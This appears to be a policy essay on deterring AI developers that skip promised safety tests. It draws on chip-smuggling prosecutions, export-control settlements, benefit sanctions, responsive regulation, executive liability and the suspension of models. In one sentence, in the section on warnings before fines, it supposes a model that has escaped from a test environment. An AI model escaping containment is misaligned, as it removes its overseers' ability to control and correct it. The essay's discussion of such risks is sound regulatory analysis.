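A fine deters a developer less if it comes years later. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year would treat a $1.2 billion fine due in five years as a cost of about $745 million today, so the chance of the maximum fine would have to be almost 7% to deter it. This reasoning also assumes that someone at the company does the calculation. If an engineer forgot the test, or two teams each thought the other was running it, a larger fine would help only if it led managers to keep better track of testing.

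### The smuggling cases

US prosecutors have relied heavily on criminal charges against individuals to enforce the chip controls. In November 2025 they charged Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The four allegedly used a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which had never sold any real estate. Two shipments carrying 400 A100 chips allegedly reached China, and officials stopped two more. Each export-control count carries up to 20 years in prison. At the time of the release, the government still had to prove the allegations.

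In a far larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 accused Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the sales manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and the contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in March 2027. As of October, Chang had not appeared in court.

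The indictment describes an attempt to defeat a site visit, which officials use to confirm where chips are. The group allegedly set up dummy servers and used a hair dryer to attach serial numbers to them. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun also made false statements to a Commerce Department officer who was inspecting servers that had already gone to China. If the dummies had fooled the officer, the visit would have produced false evidence of compliance. Instead, the deception gave prosecutors evidence that the group knew the exports were illegal.

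Prison matters more for traders because many of them can't pay a large enough fine. If a trader has $1 million and expects to make $5 million that officials will never recover, a fine can't take away the whole gain, even if the fine is certain. A company set up for smuggling may have even less to lose. Hsu's company, Hao Global, sat inactive for about ten years before it started buying chips from a vacant office suite, and it pleaded guilty alongside him. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison and the company a fine of up to twice its gross gain, according to Real America's Voice's *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling*, but a company with no assets may never pay such a fine.

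Sentences can be much shorter than the 20-year maximum. A California court sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips unlawfully, as Clough reported in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (2026). One case is weak evidence of what other defendants will get, but it suggests that the maximum overstates the expected penalty. Enforcement can also be slow. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, a California businessman, over shipments in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

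### What happened to the companies?

Companies that sold chipmaking equipment or design software to restricted Chinese buyers have mostly paid settlements. In 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence agreed to pay a $95 million administrative penalty and forfeit $45 million in a settlement that covered both civil and criminal enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

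In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment that had supplied a Chinese firm on the Entity List through a South Korean subsidiary. Alvarez & Marsal (2026) describe the settlement as the second-largest standalone penalty in BIS history and the most the law allowed. The penalty was twice the value of the transactions, so the sales came to about $126 million, and any profit on them must have been smaller than the penalty. But at a 30% margin the sales would have earned about $38 million, so a company that put its chance of being punished below 15% could still have expected to profit.

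That chance is hard to estimate from the settlements. Ethan Woolley of the research company Kharon describes an enforcement surge at the start of 2026. Almost every case involved the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which had been on the Entity List since 2020, and the penalties followed long investigations. By contrast, Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) found BIS relatively inactive overall for most of the previous year and a half and noted high staff turnover. Several large penalties in a few months may reflect old investigations finishing together more than a higher chance of getting caught today.

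Individuals can go to prison while companies pay penalties, but the conduct is not always the same. The accused smugglers allegedly forged documents and hid shipments, while BIS also pursues companies over flawed legal interpretations and poor records, as Edwards explains in *BIS’s 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). Prosecutors can also take a company to trial. On 24 November 2026 a New York jury convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries of crimes that included conspiring to steal trade secrets and violating US sanctions, according to IBTimes UK's *Tech Giant Huawei Convicted of Conspiring to Steal Trade Secrets*. Prosecutors had made the case public almost eight years earlier, and few individuals could pay for a defence that long. The jury acquitted Huawei of racketeering, and the company says it will contest the convictions.

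Super Micro itself is not a defendant, but it has received subpoenas from a federal grand jury and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Singapore is also investigating the company and complained in November that it had given only limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Super Micro says it was responsive.

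### People who lose payments for a missed step

Benefit systems have much more experience of punishing people for failing to take required steps. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions can stop or reduce payments to people who miss a jobcentre appointment or don't do enough to look for work. *Benefit Sanctions* (UK National Audit Office, 2016) examined whether this worked. Between 2010 and 2015, the department sanctioned 24% of people who claimed Jobseeker's Allowance, a payment for unemployed people. In 2015, it withheld an estimated £132 million and paid £35 million in hardship payments.

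The department could usually detect these breaches easily because its staff or contractors saw who missed an appointment. But people's punishment still varied with which organisation monitored them. Some companies running the government's Work Programme, which helped long-term unemployed people find jobs, referred more than twice as many people for sanctions as others dealing with similar groups.

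The National Audit Office criticised the department for not doing enough to find out how sanctions affected people. Studies from other countries suggested that sanctioned people were more likely to find work, but that the effect could be short-lived and the wages lower. Some people stopped claiming benefits without finding a job, and a benefit office that counted only how many people left its list would have treated them as successes.

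An AI regulator could make a similar mistake. If a developer, after being fined, withdrew its most dangerous model from the market but kept using it internally, the published count of violations would fall. The regulator would need to check whether the developer had done the missing safety work. It should also compare how its inspectors treat similar breaches, which is easier with ten companies than with hundreds of thousands of claimants.

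The comparison is limited because a penalty often takes effect sooner for a claimant than for a large developer, and does the claimant more harm. A claimant may miss an appointment because of illness, and losing a few weeks' payments can leave them without money for food. They can appeal, but the payments normally stop in the meantime. A large developer has staff to track deadlines, and it can often delay paying a fine until its appeal ends.

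### Warnings before fines

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that regulators start with persuasion and become tougher only if a company doesn't cooperate. They picture the sanctions as a pyramid. Most cases end at the wide base, where officials explain the rule and ask the company to fix the problem. If that fails, officials can move up to a formal warning, a civil penalty, prosecution and finally the suspension or loss of a licence. The mild steps work partly because the company knows that severe ones are available.

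For a developer that ran 300 of the 500 questions it had promised, the sequence might be:

1. Officials ask for the test logs and an explanation.
2. They set a date for completing the other 200 questions.
3. If the developer misses the date, they make its promise legally binding and demand monthly reports.
4. If it breaks that promise, they fine it.
5. If it still refuses, they block its next release until the test is complete.

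This suits the continuous supervision of a small number of large developers because the regulator deals with the same companies repeatedly. Officials can treat a company that missed the same deadline last year differently from one that made a single honest mistake. The company has a reason to protect its reputation, since a warning leads to closer checks later. In the deterrence sum, a warning imposes almost no penalty itself but raises both p and F for the next breach.

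Escalation works poorly against a smuggler, who can set up a company, ship $50 million of chips and close the company before a second warning arrives. Authorities have to rely on severely punishing the few smugglers they catch and on stopping goods before they leave.

The European Commission already has most of the enforcement steps it needs, from informal discussions to fines and an order to withdraw a model. California's SB 53 sets out fewer, with no formal warning or binding improvement plan, so the attorney general has to persuade a developer informally or sue. The November proposals to license verifiers and share their findings with officials could provide some of the missing steps, if legislators adopt them.

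Starting with persuasion can let a developer escape punishment for its first breach. If a developer knows that officials always start with a friendly question, it can skip a test, release the model and complete the work only if somebody asks. A regulator can avoid this by reserving warnings for breaches that the company reports itself or that pose little danger. If a model has already escaped from a test environment, starting with persuasion could leave too little time to prevent further harm. The California DMV, for example, suspended Cruise's permits without first working through milder measures.

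Officials can also become too lenient over a long relationship, because they may come to depend on the company's experts or hope to work there later. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest giving public-interest groups access to the same information as the regulator, so that outsiders can object if officials stay at the bottom of the pyramid too long. AI companies would resist this where the information includes trade secrets, but a list of missed deadlines and the official response to each would reveal little about how a model works.

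### Should executives answer personally?

A fine large enough to deter a company might barely affect the person who decides to skip a test. The fine falls mostly on shareholders, who usually didn't know the test was skipped. Suppose an executive will get a $5 million bonus for releasing a model on time and owns 0.01% of the company. A $1.2 billion fine would reduce the value of the executive's shares by about $120,000. If the chance of the fine is 4%, which is where it begins to deter the company, the executive's expected loss is only about $5,000. The executive may also have left before the company is fined.

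SB 53 does little to change this, because its penalty section applies to large developers and not to their staff. Making executives liable would put some of the risk on the people who make the decisions, and a company can't serve an executive's prison sentence or professional ban for them.

The danger in enforcing against a company is that it may shift the blame to individuals. After the March indictment, Super Micro said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies, and that it had put two employees on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, later told investors that the company was a victim. In August a board inquiry reported finding no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme, and the company dismissed some staff for breaking its rules, according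 to Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026).

This doesn't show that Super Micro made scapegoats of anyone. Sun has admitted his part, and one of the accused was a co-founder and board member. But the company's inquiries are weak grounds for deciding who was responsible. In 2024 a board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone had tried to get around export controls. If the dates in the court records are right, the smuggling was under way at the time. To hold the right people responsible, a prosecutor needs the original messages as well as the company's summary of them.

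Personal liability could also encourage concealment. An engineer may hesitate to report that a test never took place if doing so might send a colleague to prison. Managers may put less in writing or ask lawyers to run every review so that the results stay confidential. Skipped steps would then be much harder to find, because many ways of finding them depend on logs, emails and staff who are willing to talk.

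Lawmakers could reduce both problems by requiring one named executive to sign a statement that the promised tests took place. The executive would face punishment for knowingly signing a false statement or failing to make reasonable checks, but not for honestly reporting a failure. Britain has used a similar approach for banks since 2016. Senior managers have written responsibilities, and regulators can act against a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. A signature, like an audit, is better for confirming that a company ran a test than for confirming that its model is safe.

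An executive can also avoid conviction when the company does not. Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, reached a deferred prosecution agreement in 2021 and prosecutors later dropped the charges against her, but the company went to trial and lost. Charging both at the start gives prosecutors more options, and a person facing prison may be willing to explain what the company knew.

### Suspending a developer that others depend on

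A fine affects a developer's finances, while a suspension can affect everyone who uses its models. If a hospital, a bank and thousands of software companies rely on a developer that skipped a safety test, switching off its models could do more harm that week than the skipped test would have done. The developer knows this, so it may not believe a threat of suspension. When Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the White House order in June, customers who had done nothing wrong lost access.

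Even a small chance of suspension could still deter the hypothetical $40 billion company. It takes in about $3.3 billion a month, so if it lost all of that revenue during a month's suspension, a chance above 1.5% would outweigh a $50 million gain. This overestimates the loss, because some customers would wait and the company would save on computing costs. But the expected loss from a credible threat of suspension can be much larger than any fine available under SB 53.

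Officials can make the threat more believable by narrowing it. They could block the developer's next model while leaving current ones in service, since nobody depends on an unreleased model. They could also stop the developer from accepting new customers, or restrict only the dangerous function. These measures wouldn't be enough if a model already in use was dangerous. For that case, hospitals and other essential users would need a second supplier and a tested plan for switching before officials ordered a suspension.
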